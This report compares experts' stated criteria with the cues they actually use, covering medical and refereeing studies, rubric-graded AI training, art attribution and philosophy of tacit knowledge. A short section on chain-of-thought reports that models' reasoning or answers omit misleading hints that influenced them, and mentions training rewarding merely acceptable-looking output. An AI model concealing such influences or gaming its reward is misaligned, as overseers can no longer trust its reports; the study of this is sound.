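# Do experts' stated criteria match the cues they use? Tacit judgment and the evaluation of model reasoning

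## Stated criteria, used cues and valid cues

Doctors, editors, examiners and art historians can usually list what they look for when they judge a case. Psychologists, philosophers and education researchers have all studied whether such lists match what actually influences experts' judgments. The question now also has practical importance because AI developers use these lists to grade and train their models.

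Suppose a mathematician referees papers for a journal. When the editor asks how she decides, she says she checks that every step of a proof follows from the steps before it. The editor then goes through two hundred of her reports and finds a pattern she has never mentioned. When a step is hard to check, she tends to let it pass if she knows the author's name and to ask for more detail if she doesn't.

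A cue is any feature of a case that could inform a judgment about it, whether or not anyone has named it. Examples include a gap in an argument and the author's name on the title page. Stated criteria are the standards an expert gives as grounds for judging. Used cues are those that change the expert's verdict when they vary and everything else is held fixed. Valid cues are those that indicate the truth or quality being judged. Researchers can collect stated criteria through interviews. To find used cues, they need an experiment or policy capturing, which fits a statistical model to many of a judge's decisions to infer how much each cue weighed. To find valid cues, they need some knowledge of the right answer that does not come from the expert.

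Nothing forces these sets to coincide, and they can come apart in four ways:

- Stated but unused: a teacher lists originality among her standards, but her marks are the same for original and conventional essays.
- Used but unstated: a radiologist grows suspicious at a faint asymmetry that he never mentions when he explains how he reads a scan.
- Used but invalid: an interviewer gives tall candidates higher scores for a desk job.
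- Valid but unused: a blood result on the chart predicts relapse, and the doctor's prognosis is the same whatever it shows.

One cue can fall under several of these at once. The interviewer probably doesn't mention height either.

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), Evans, Harries and colleagues asked family doctors around Plymouth, England, to rate how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 imaginary patients. Afterwards, 31 of 34 doctors said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe, but it had a statistically significant effect on the ratings of only 7 of 33. A test with 130 cases can miss a small influence, but the average weight was also tiny, at 0.06 on a scale where 1 would mean that nothing else counted, compared with 0.38 for cholesterol level. The mismatch ran mostly in one direction, since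 doctors who said they ignored a cue usually did ignore it.

Economists provide an example of the opposite. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) showed 2,425 economists the same statements about economics and randomly varied the name attached to each. Agreement fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation when a less mainstream name replaced a mainstream one, and by more than a third of a standard deviation when the name was removed. Yet 82% of the participants said that people should attend only to a statement's content. That answer is about how people *should* judge, so an economist could give it while knowing that names sway her.

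Whether a famous name is a valid cue depends on what the referee is there to assess. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent referees the same manuscript under different names. When only a prominent researcher's name appeared, 23% of referees recommended rejection, compared with 48% when no name appeared and 65% when only a little-known author's name appeared. The text was identical, so the names could not have marked any difference in its quality. One could still argue that an author's record is some evidence about the parts of a paper that referees can't check quickly. But if the referee is there to judge this manuscript on its merits, the 42-point gap between the two names is hard to defend.

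Mathematicians behave somewhat like the invented referee, but only for some arguments. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked 190 research mathematicians to rate how persuasive they found various arguments, from 0 to 100. Ratings of an argument based on a picture were 17 points higher when readers were told that the eminent analyst J. E. Littlewood had written it. Naming the author did not raise ratings of a formal proof by induction, or of a harder formal proof by George Pólya in a second experiment. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue that the author's name matters only when readers are still unsure after reading the argument.

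Prescribing also provides an example of valid cues going unused. In *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients* (2000), 38 doctors near Stockholm judged written descriptions of real patients. One in four doctors took no account of existing coronary heart disease, although under Swedish guidelines every patient who had it should have received drugs. Validity here means agreement with a guideline, which is a stand-in for what would have helped the patients.

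### Sincerity, self-knowledge and being right

Someone who learns about the referee's reports might call her a hypocrite, say that she doesn't understand her own mind, or conclude that her verdicts are worthless. The first charge is about whether she believes the account she gives, and the second is about whether that account matches the cues she uses. The third is about whether she accepts sound proofs and rejects unsound ones, which she could do very well while describing her method badly.

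The Stockholm doctors show how far the cues people use can diverge from the valid ones. Measured against the guideline, a quarter of the doctors were wrong on its central point, even though the group had good insight into its own strategies.

Mathematicians can also be candid about letting a proof's authorship influence their judgment. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) gave nine mathematicians short proofs with some details missing, first as a colleague's work and then as a student's. Most accepted a proof from the colleague and were more critical of the same text from the student. Several said that authorship made the difference, and one explained that she read a colleague's proof assuming it would be correct. She accurately described the cue she used, but its validity depends on how reliable her colleagues' proofs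 are.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes earlier research on the marking of student work, according to which markers often judge holistically, "with explicit criteria primarily used post hoc to justify grades". They draw on tacit knowledge, which shows in a person's performance but which the person has not put, or cannot put, into words. Someone who had only the criteria might therefore give different grades, and AI developers often put a grading program in that position. This doesn't imply that the markers are lying or that their grades are bad.

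### How expert criteria reach AI systems

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Another program can check the model's answer when it is a number or working code, but no such check exists for a legal memo or advice to a patient. Developers increasingly rely on rubrics for that kind of work.

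A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to score an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing and describes its spread through AI research. Experts write some rubrics. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, about ten per dialogue. This is expensive, so many developers have language models write the rubrics instead. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models used reference answers to write lists of 7 to 20 criteria for questions in medicine and science. Even if an expert wrote the reference answer, no expert stated the criteria, so findings about what experts leave unsaid apply to these rubrics only indirectly.

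A model grader is a language model that scores another model's output, usually against a rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe a typical design. The grader receives the answer and one criterion at a time, so that its verdict on one point doesn't colour its verdict on the next. For a yes-or-no criterion it returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a short explanation. Software then combines the verdicts. Leaving aside criteria the grader could not assess, and writing $w_i$ for the weight of criterion $i$ and $v_i$ for the verdict (1 if met, 0 if not), the score is

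$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

with anything below 0 raised to 0. Negative weights act as penalties. Say a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for sending the patient to hospital, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 2 for plain language, and takes off 4 for naming a drug dose without asking about other medicines. An answer that sends the patient to hospital in plain words but also names a dose scores (5 + 2 − 4)/10, or 0.3.

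The grader also makes errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tested one on students' chemistry answers that teaching staff had already marked point by point. It agreed with the staff on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and giving it five worked examples raised agreement to 80.7%.

*EvoRubrics* (2026) describes two ways developers use the resulting number. It can be an evaluation result, which a buyer or a regulator uses to judge how good a model is. It can also be the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers, each answer is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calculates the reward the same way as a test score, by multiplying each criterion's score by its weight and adding the results.

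The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes doing this at scale for a model that writes research reports. At one stage of training, the main source of reward was a model grader with a rubric. The developers first let the grader mark each criterion as "fully", "partially" or "not" satisfied. Graders and human experts agreed less often about "partially", so the developers counted that grade as a failure for desirable qualities. They also observed that agreement with experts often depended more on the quality of the rubric than on the strength of the grader. If that holds generally, the weak point is writing down what good work looks like.

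Only stated criteria pass through that point, and the consequences depend on the kind of mismatch. If the Plymouth doctors had written a rubric, it would have listed family history, which is a real risk factor, and a grader would have counted it every time. Their rubric might well have been better than their own prescribing. The radiologist's rubric would omit the faint asymmetry he responds to, which makes it worse if the asymmetry is a valid cue and better if it is a prejudice. Even a list that names every cue can miss how an expert combines them. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* quotes Hug (2024), who found that peer reviewers "integrate the criteria using complex rules", whereas a rubric score is usually a sum.

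An older method avoids the list. Developers show people two answers, ask which is better, and train models on the choices. This is a form of comparative judgment, and the choices reflect people's biases as well as whatever cues they use, including the ones they could not name. Chen and colleagues complain that such signals give little insight into why an answer won.

### Why people want to judge the reasoning as well as the answer

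Many current language models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. According to Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, its main purpose is to improve performance, but a person or another model can also inspect the written steps.

One reason to do so is that a right answer can rest on a bad argument. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from three leading models. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning. One question was, in effect, whether the resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model's answer was "down", with the justification that the *amplitude* falls. The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass, a reason the solution did not give.

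Only one other solution was as badly flawed. In the remaining 22, the error was in a side remark, an attempt that the model dropped or repaired, or a calculation that had little effect on the answer. Two cases in 154 is not many, and for questions like these, checking answers against a key would catch nearly every solution whose argument failed. There is more reason to read the steps when no key exists, or when training has rewarded a model for output that looks acceptable but was produced in a way nobody wanted.

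A model's written reasoning can also reveal influences that its answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested models with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the written reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the visible answer did not. The reasoning can be incomplete too, since neither text acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of cases. A model's account of how it reached an answer can omit a cue it used, just as the referee's does.

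*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two criteria for grading written reasoning: legibility, which is how well a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer the text includes, on a scale from 0 to 4. A model grader can apply both. Neither measures whether the steps are correct, so a wrong solution can score well on both.

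## Art attribution: an early attempt to write down the expert's method

Many Renaissance paintings are unsigned, and the signatures that survive can mislead. According to Morelli's *Italian Masters in German Galleries*, Niccolò Rondinello signed many of his own pictures with the name of his master, Giovanni Bellini. Contracts and inventories settle who painted some works. For the rest, museums and buyers have long turned to connoisseurs, specialists who judge authorship by looking at the paintings.

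Giovanni Morelli (1816–1891) was an Italian senator with a degree in medicine. From 1874 he published on Italian painting under the name of an invented Russian scholar, Ivan Lermolieff. He admired the connoisseur Otto Mündler but thought Mündler made serious mistakes because he relied on memory and intuition. Morelli wanted attributions to rest on "tangible facts perceptible to every observing eye", so that others could check them. In this report's terms, he was trying to replace an expert's overall judgment with stated criteria.

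### Morelli's method

The procedure, as Ginzburg (1980), in *Morelli, Freud and Sherlock Holmes*, and Morelli himself describe it, goes roughly like this:

1. Set aside the features that everyone notices, such as the composition and the expressions on the faces.
2. Study pictures whose authorship is secure, and learn how each painter drew minor parts like ears, hands and fingernails.
3. Find the same parts in the doubtful picture, allowing for whatever restorers have repainted.
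4. Compare the two. A match is evidence for that painter, and a mismatch is a reason to try another name.

Morelli wrote that Botticelli's fingernails were square with black outlines, that Bellini's ears were round and fleshy, and that Titian made the ball of the thumb too large. He printed diagrams of typical ears and hands so readers could compare for themselves.

Morelli trusted the ear over the face because he thought it showed a painter's habits, which he compared to the favourite words that speakers use without noticing. A painter thinks hard about a Madonna's face and follows the conventions of the day, but draws her ear "by force of habit, almost unconsciously", in a phrase of Morelli's that Ginzburg quotes. Copyists imitate what a painter is famous for, such as the upturned eyes of Perugino's figures or the smiles of Leonardo's women, but don't attend to the ears and draw them in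 their own way.

The argument assumes that a painter's habits are stable and that other people fail to pick them up. The second assumption is less secure. A pupil who spends years drawing beside a master may learn to draw ears the way the master does, and a forger could study Morelli's diagrams once he had published them.

Morelli also said that the method worked only for genuine artists with a style of their own, not for imitators. He thought it best suited painters of the fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries, and that the mannerisms of later painters were poor guides. He warned that the eye needs very long practice before it sees forms correctly, which is hard to reconcile with his appeal to facts that every observing eye can perceive.

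### The Dresden *Venus*

Morelli's most famous attribution concerns a painting in Dresden of a naked woman asleep in a landscape. The gallery's catalogue listed it as a probable copy, by the seventeenth-century painter Sassoferrato, of a lost work by Titian. Morelli said it was an original by Giorgione, a Venetian who died in 1510 and left very few pictures.

Most of his case came from documents. In 1525 an anonymous visitor to a house in Venice noted a sleeping Venus by Giorgione, with a landscape and a Cupid that Titian had finished. The seventeenth-century writer Carlo Ridolfi mentioned a similar picture in the same family's house. The Dresden painting had no Cupid, but the gallery's catalogue recorded that one had sat at Venus's feet and that restorers had removed its damaged remains.

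Morelli mentioned the minor forms only in a footnote. He listed the pinched folds of the white cloth, the oval of the face, a streak of light on the houses in the background, and the thumb, which he thought Giorgione and Titian painted quite differently. Uglow (2011) points out in *The “New” Giorgione* that Morelli cut the footnote from the 1891 edition.

Later evidence supports much of his verdict. X-ray photographs show fragments of the Cupid, according to DailyArt's *Sleeping Venus*, and this ties the painting more firmly to the note of 1525. The gallery's entry in Google Arts & Culture's *Sleeping Venus* lists Giorgione as the painter and Titian as an additional artist. The Ark of Grace's *Venere dormiente (c.1508-1510)* explains that restorers have worked on the picture so often that its condition no longer shows reliably who painted which part.

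This is a success for Morelli but only weak support for his method, because the Cupid and the documents would point to Giorgione whatever the thumb looked like. Morelli also seems to have made a mistake in the footnote, where he called the light on the houses "quite Giorgionesque" although the note he relied on said that Titian had finished the landscape. Uglow observes that the same group of buildings appears in several paintings by Titian.

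Morelli also wrote that he had recognised Giorgione's hand before he knew that the old note described such a picture. If that is true, the attribution began with him looking at the painting, and his own account is the only evidence of which features he was looking at.

### Friedländer and the impression of the whole

Max Friedländer, a German specialist in early Netherlandish painting who ran Berlin's picture gallery, thought that attribution normally begins with an immediate impression. In his book *On Art and Connoisseurship* (1942), he described glancing at a picture and naming Memling, a fifteenth-century painter in Bruges, before he had examined its forms. He held that such certainty comes from the impression of the whole and never from an analysis of the parts. On this view, a connoisseur who then lists details such as ears and folds is checking a verdict or defending it to others.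 Uglow cites Friedländer as suspecting that Morelli's talk of science was a rhetorical strategy.

Friedländer's account will seem plausible to anyone who has recognised a friend from behind. But it describes how reaching a verdict feels and doesn't identify the cues that produced it. An expert who glances at a painting sees the ears as well as the composition. Friedländer could therefore be right that he never consulted a list even if Morelli was right that minor forms are the valid cues, and Friedländer may even have been using those cues himself. Their real disagreement is over whether someone without an expert's eye could reach the same verdict from the list.

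Friedländer's account also has the practical drawback that when two connoisseurs have different impressions, neither can show the other where the mistake lies. Morelli's readers could at least look at the thumb and disagree with him about it.

In the chapter *On value of determination of authorship*, Friedländer openly admitted that he had hundreds and hundreds of photographs of Netherlandish pictures that he could not attribute. He thought most of these pictures were "valueless and devoid of character", and concluded that the many unknown painters had mainly produced unimportant things. He may have been right, but his explanation resembles Morelli's rule that his own method did not apply to imitators. Each man could explain a failure by saying that the painter wasn't good enough, which makes both accounts harder to test.

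### Did Morelli use his own criteria?

Morelli sometimes did. The *Concert*, a painting of three musicians in the Pitti Palace in Florence, was one of the most admired works attributed to Giorgione. Morelli rejected the attribution because of the form of the hands and ear and the poses of the figures, and suggested that an early work by Titian might lie under the repainting. The museum now attributes the painting to Titian.

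Elsewhere Morelli's criteria are hard to find. He attributed another picture in the Pitti to Giorgione "without further credentials" because he thought a boy's half-shadowed head was so "thoroughly Giorgionesque". He identified a Madonna in Madrid as a Giorgione "at once", but the Prado now attributes it to Titian. When he did list Giorgione's characteristic forms, he included long oval faces and a hand with an outstretched forefinger, and ended the list with "&c." Uglow comments that pointing is far too common in Renaissance painting to identify a painter.

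A private letter shows the order of events more clearly. In January 1881 Morelli's friend Jean Paul Richter sent him a photograph of a print after a painting of Judith. Morelli replied that it had *immediately* given him the impression of a genuine Giorgione, then mentioned the oval of the face, the left leg and the folds of the drapery. He gave none of these reasons in print. We can't tell from the letter whether the oval face caused the impression or came to mind afterwards. Psychologists have since run experiments on the features people report after reaching a verdict.

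He also sometimes overruled his list. He denied that one picture was by Botticelli because its hands looked "absolutely lifeless", even though they had "the master's typical form". If liveliness could outweigh a matching hand, he was using a cue that no diagram could convey.

His attributions based on minor forms were not always upheld, either. In 1891 he attributed a *Nymph and Satyr* to Giorgione, citing the low forehead, the hair at the temples, the closely set eyes and the tapering fingers. Uglow reports that scholars now accept the painting as an early work by Dosso Dossi, a painter from Ferrara.

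Historians disagree about how to interpret the method. Ginzburg takes it at face value and compares it to the way Sherlock Holmes reads cigarette ash and Freud reads slips of the tongue. He also suspects that many critics who scorned the method quietly went on using it. Uglow replies that Morelli wrote in the voice of a comic Russian, combined the study of form with a search for the artist's spirit, and may never have meant the science seriously. The philosopher Richard Wollheim, whose 1973 essay Uglow summarises, came to see the method as a way of "correcting or refining judgement". Wollheim's reading fits the cases best because it explains why Morelli relied so heavily on ears when he rejected a picture but gave them little weight when he fell for one. Morelli also wrote in 1891 that the method was only an aid.

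In his 1894 essay *Rudiments of Connoisseurship*, Bernard Berenson (1865–1959), the most successful of Morelli's followers, ranked forms by how much they reveal about authorship, which is close to a weighted rubric. Ears, hands and folds of cloth came near the top because painters draw them by habit and they express little. Features such as the mouth and eyes came lower. Yet he also wrote in the essay that a connoisseur's most essential equipment is a sense of quality, which he did not try to reduce to rules. Uglow quotes Berenson's warning to readers not to be "foolish enough to take him [Morelli] at his word".

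### A forged Vermeer

In *Connoisseurship and Art History*, the cultural historian Burke (2025) stresses the need to verify a connoisseur's intuition with evidence. For most old pictures, the only evidence is another connoisseur's opinion. Han van Meegeren's forgeries are an exception because he confessed.

In September 1937 the Dutch art historian Abraham Bredius examined a painting of Christ at supper in Emmaus. Two months later he announced it in the *Burlington Magazine* as a work by Johannes Vermeer, and perhaps Vermeer's masterpiece. He pointed to the signature, the small dots of light paint on the bread, the blue and yellow of the clothes and the depth of feeling in the scene. He also wrote that he didn't need the signature or the dots to be convinced. A museum in Rotterdam bought the painting.

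Van Meegeren had painted it shortly before. In 1945 the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling another "Vermeer" that had gone to Hermann Göring, and he defended himself by saying he had painted it. He painted one more in custody to prove he could. Chemists then found a synthetic resin in the paint of his Vermeers that nobody could have used in the seventeenth century.

Bredius's article relies on his impression of the whole painting, much as Friedländer recommended, and on a list of details. Both misled him. The details were there because van Meegeren knew what experts looked for in a Vermeer and had included it. Morelli assumed that a copyist would overlook the telling feature, but Vermeer's dots were famous by 1937, so a forger would know to paint them.

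Agents of the dealer Joseph Duveen saw the picture in the same autumn and correctly reported by telegram that it was a "rotten fake". We can't tell from the telegram which cues they used. They may also have been more suspicious because someone was trying to sell them the painting at a very high price.

### The Getty kouros

A kouros is an ancient Greek statue of a standing naked youth. In 1983 a dealer offered one in unusually good condition to the J. Paul Getty Museum in California, which bought it two years later. Malcolm Gladwell's *Blink* (2005) made it a popular example of experts who see the truth before they can explain it. The reports that people quote most often are these:

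- Federico Zeri, an art historian on the museum's board, saw the statue in 1983. Its fingernails looked wrong to him, though he couldn't immediately say why.
- Evelyn Harrison, a specialist in Greek sculpture, saw it at about the same time. On hearing that the museum was about to buy it, she said she was sorry. She named no feature.
- Thomas Hoving, a former director of the Metropolitan Museum in New York, saw it some months later. The first word that came to him was "fresh", an odd one for a statue supposedly 2,500 years old.
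- Stanley Margolis, a geologist, examined a sample of the marble before the purchase. He found an altered surface layer and concluded that it had taken centuries to form.
- Angelos Delivorrias, a museum director in Athens, discussed a mismatch between the statue's style and the source of its marble. He also said that he had felt an "intuitive repulsion" on first seeing it.

The evidence against the statue grew after the purchase. A letter in its ownership papers was dated 1952 but had a postcode that did not exist until about twenty years later. Other researchers showed that the surface layer was weaker proof of age than Margolis had thought. Critics also argued that the hair, body and feet resembled statues from different decades and regions.

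None of this is conclusive. Dealers attach false papers to looted antiquities as well as to fakes, and only about two hundred kouroi survive, so nobody knows exactly how much their styles could vary. For years the museum's label gave the date as about 530 BC "or modern forgery". The museum took the statue off display in 2018 without settling whether it was genuine.

We therefore can't yet say that the experts who doubted the kouros at first sight were right. We also know of their first impressions mostly from accounts people gave years later, when doubts about the statue were public. Some specialists who saw it in the 1980s thought it genuine. Their first reactions were presumably just as quick, but hardly anyone retells them.

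Zeri seems to have noticed the statue's fingernails without working through a list, and they are exactly the kind of minor form Morelli recommended examining. If the statue is a fake, that would fit both Morelli's theory about which cues are valid and Friedländer's account of how experts come to notice them.

### The Rembrandt Research Project

The problem is larger with Rembrandt because he taught many pupils to paint like him. Bredius catalogued more than 600 paintings as Rembrandt's in 1935, which later scholars thought was far too many. In 1968 a group of Dutch art historians founded the Rembrandt Research Project to examine the paintings one by one and publish the reasons for each decision.

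Members travelled in pairs to inspect the pictures and described the wood or canvas, the paint layers, the signature and the style under fixed headings. They then put each painting in one of three categories: A for works by Rembrandt, B for works they could neither accept nor reject, and C for works by somebody else. Three volumes covering his work up to 1642 appeared between 1982 and 1989.

The founders had hoped that laboratory methods would settle many of the attributions. X-rays and tree-ring dating of panels can expose later imitations. But most of the doubtful pictures turned out to come from Rembrandt's own time, and often from his workshop, where pupils used the same materials as he did. Attributions therefore still depended on style. CODART (2015), a network of museum curators, says that in general technical findings often allow several interpretations, so art historians must accept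 judgments based partly on intuition.

To judge by style, the team needed an idea of how much Rembrandt's style could vary. It tended to assume that he developed steadily and that his paintings from any one period would resemble each other. Ernst van de Wetering, who had joined as a young assistant, came to think this assumption was wrong, because Rembrandt experimented and could work in different manners in the same year. A narrow criterion is also hard to correct, because once a team has rejected the untypical paintings, the rest look consistent, which seems to justify the criterion.

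In 1993 the four senior members withdrew and van de Wetering took over. He dropped the three categories and arranged the later volumes by subject, so that he could compare self-portraits with other self-portraits. He also treated attribution as a matter of probability, in which several independent kinds of evidence might support the same conclusion even if none was decisive. In the last volume, published in 2014, he returned to Rembrandt about 70 paintings earlier scholars had rejected, including some his former colleagues had placed in category C.

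No confession or contract has shown that the 70 pictures are Rembrandt's. One scholar's judgment replaced a committee's, so we can't conclude that the explicit criteria failed and a better judge corrected them. The published criteria did let van de Wetering identify the assumption he disagreed with, which he could not have done from a list of verdicts without reasons.

### What a few famous cases can show

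These cases show what can happen, but not how often it does. Bredius's mistake shows that an eminent specialist can be certain and wrong, and that a forger can reproduce the features experts name. In his letter about the *Judith*, the connoisseur Morelli privately reported an impression first and details second.

Morelli reattributed hundreds of works, 46 of them in one Dresden gallery, according to History Today's *The Birth of Giovanni Morelli*. His biographer Jaynie Anderson reports that he thought his method was about 80 per cent accurate, and that recent attempts to check him have produced a similar figure. That would be a very good record, but the checks compare his attributions with the views of later art historians, many of whom learned their trade from his books. They also don't show whether he reached those attributions by comparing details such as ears.

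The stories people retell are also an unrepresentative sample, because they rarely include routine cases in which a curator named the right painter and accurately explained why. To find out whether connoisseurs use the cues they name, someone would have to show them many pictures of known authorship, withhold the painters' names, and change one feature at a time. That is difficult with old paintings because nobody knows who painted most of the unsigned ones.

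## What it means to know more than one can say

Tacit knowledge includes both what a person has not put into words and what she cannot. The difference matters when compiling a list of an expert's criteria. If a radiologist responds to an asymmetry that nobody has asked him about, a good question may be enough to get it onto the list. If he can't name it, someone else might still find it by studying his decisions. If it can't be put into words at all, it will be missing from any list.

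### Attending to the whole

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with skills. A cyclist may ride well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance.

He explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. We have *focal* awareness of what we attend to, and *subsidiary* awareness of what we rely on while attending to it. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the feel of the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on its features. Tacit knowing is the act of combining such particulars into a whole. Because we aren't attending to the particulars, we often can't say what they are, and when we do attend to them we tend to lose our grasp of the whole. For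 example, a word loses its meaning when someone repeats it twenty times while listening to its sound.

This would explain how Friedländer could have relied on Morelli's details without noticing them. It may also explain why people describe faces so poorly. Polanyi pointed out that the British police put together likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, and even then used the picture as only one clue among others.

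Polanyi turned to psychology for evidence. Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables very briefly and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to expect the shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong syllables when asked. In an experiment by Hefferline's group, people learned to switch off an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. Polanyi noted that people could easily see the shock syllables for themselves once someone had pointed them out, whereas nobody could feel the twitch. Yet the experimenters could detect even the twitch by amplifying its electrical signal a million times, so in both experiments an observer could describe what the subjects could not.

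Polanyi accepted that observers can analyse a skill. He replied that people had the skill before the analysis, and that a learner who has practised every fragment must still discover how to coordinate them. He once gave a formula for cycling, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes. A rider who is tipping over by an angle $\alpha$ at speed $v$ must steer along a curve whose radius $r$ satisfies

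$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}$$

Nobody can ride a bicycle by calculating this, though a robot with fast enough reactions might. A rule can therefore describe a skill correctly without helping a person learn it.

### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that people act intelligently by consulting rules. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagined a good chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

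Ryle also argued that the idea leads to an infinite regress. Philosophers disagree about how exactly his argument runs. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* has these premises, here in plainer words:

1. Anyone who performs an action uses her knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use her knowledge of a fact, a person must contemplate that fact.
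4. Contemplating a fact is itself an action.

Suppose a cook makes an omelette using her knowledge of how to make one (1). If this is knowledge of a fact (2), she must contemplate that fact to use it (3). But contemplating it is also an action (4), so she must know how to do that too, which requires contemplating another fact, and so on without end. She could therefore never make the omelette. Since people do make omelettes, at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected the second, that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact.

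Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that the first premise is plausible only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips uses no such knowledge. With that restriction, the regress stops as soon as someone contemplates a fact without intending to. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red, but she doesn't intend to contemplate it. Carl Ginet had earlier attacked the third premise, observing that people turn a doorknob to leave a room without contemplating any fact about doorknobs.

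These replies deal with the argument above, but less clearly with the case of the chess player. Brian Weatherson has revived the regress by starting from intelligent performances, whether or not they are intentional. A player can choose a maxim for a position well or badly, so the choice seems to need know-how of its own. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson's view answer that a good choice can be evidence of know-how even if no know-how guided it.

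Stanley and Williamson's view that know-how is knowledge of facts has another difficulty. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells a pupil, "That is a way you could swim." The pupil now knows a fact about how to swim but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson say that to know how, she must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", a way of grasping it that goes with being able to swim. Critics find this obscure. The dispute hardly matters to someone writing a list of criteria, because either know-how isn't knowledge of facts, or it is knowledge of facts that a person must grasp in a way that reading a sentence doesn't guarantee.

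Ryle wrote that one can always, in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and that logicians can extract a formula from good arguments and teach it. He held that the practice comes first, since people made good arguments before Aristotle wrote any formulas down. He also rejected the suggestion that a good player knows the maxims "implicitly". If he was right, an expert who states a rule may be composing a description of her practice rather than reporting a rule she consulted, though the description could still be accurate.

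### No rule applies itself

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a related argument, in which a teacher trains a pupil to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and believes he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain again, but the pupil could misunderstand that explanation too, because any finite set of examples fits more than one continuation, and any rule for interpreting them must itself be interpreted. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule must ultimately rest on a practice in which people have been trained. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes a similar point about assembly instructions, which help only a reader who already knows what a screwdriver is and how to use it.

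A rubric has the same limitation. The criterion "Explains technical terms" doesn't settle whether "amplitude" is a technical term for this audience. The author can add a definition, but a grader must then apply it.

The argument shows that a list works only for readers who can already apply it. Researchers have to test whether a particular list works for particular readers. Because the argument holds for every instruction, including "turn left at the church", which people follow successfully all the time, it can't show that radiology is harder to write down than arithmetic.

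### Copying a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins studied what happens when scientists try to learn a technique from written instructions. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful infrared laser that uses carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and later five in North America. He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working laser.

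Secrecy was part of the explanation. One scientist said to Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But the experts also left out things they didn't know themselves. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that a circuit diagram shows a wire running from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. People working from the diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. The wire's inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, then stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser mounted the capacitor close to the electrode, and at first many did so without knowing why.

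Some of what the experts *did* say was unhelpful. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. A British group found this impossibly difficult, but an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked well.

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds:

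- *Relational*: things people could describe if someone made the effort. They may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear.
- *Somatic*: things our bodies can do but we can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- *Collective*: knowledge that belongs to a society, such as how to use its language.

Collins argues in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that collective knowledge will resist this "as far as we can foresee". He says much of what the laser builders knew was relational, meaning it was tacit "for no deep reason". He also stresses that the three kinds of knowledge usually occur together. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but he thinks it can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal, because that depends on what a community will accept.

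Collective tacit knowledge is the most disputed kind. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a social account of how people understand and interpret each other can explain the same facts without it. Language models have since learned to use language fluently from examples, without anyone writing out all the rules. This suggests that a machine can acquire such knowledge through training rather than from a list of rules.

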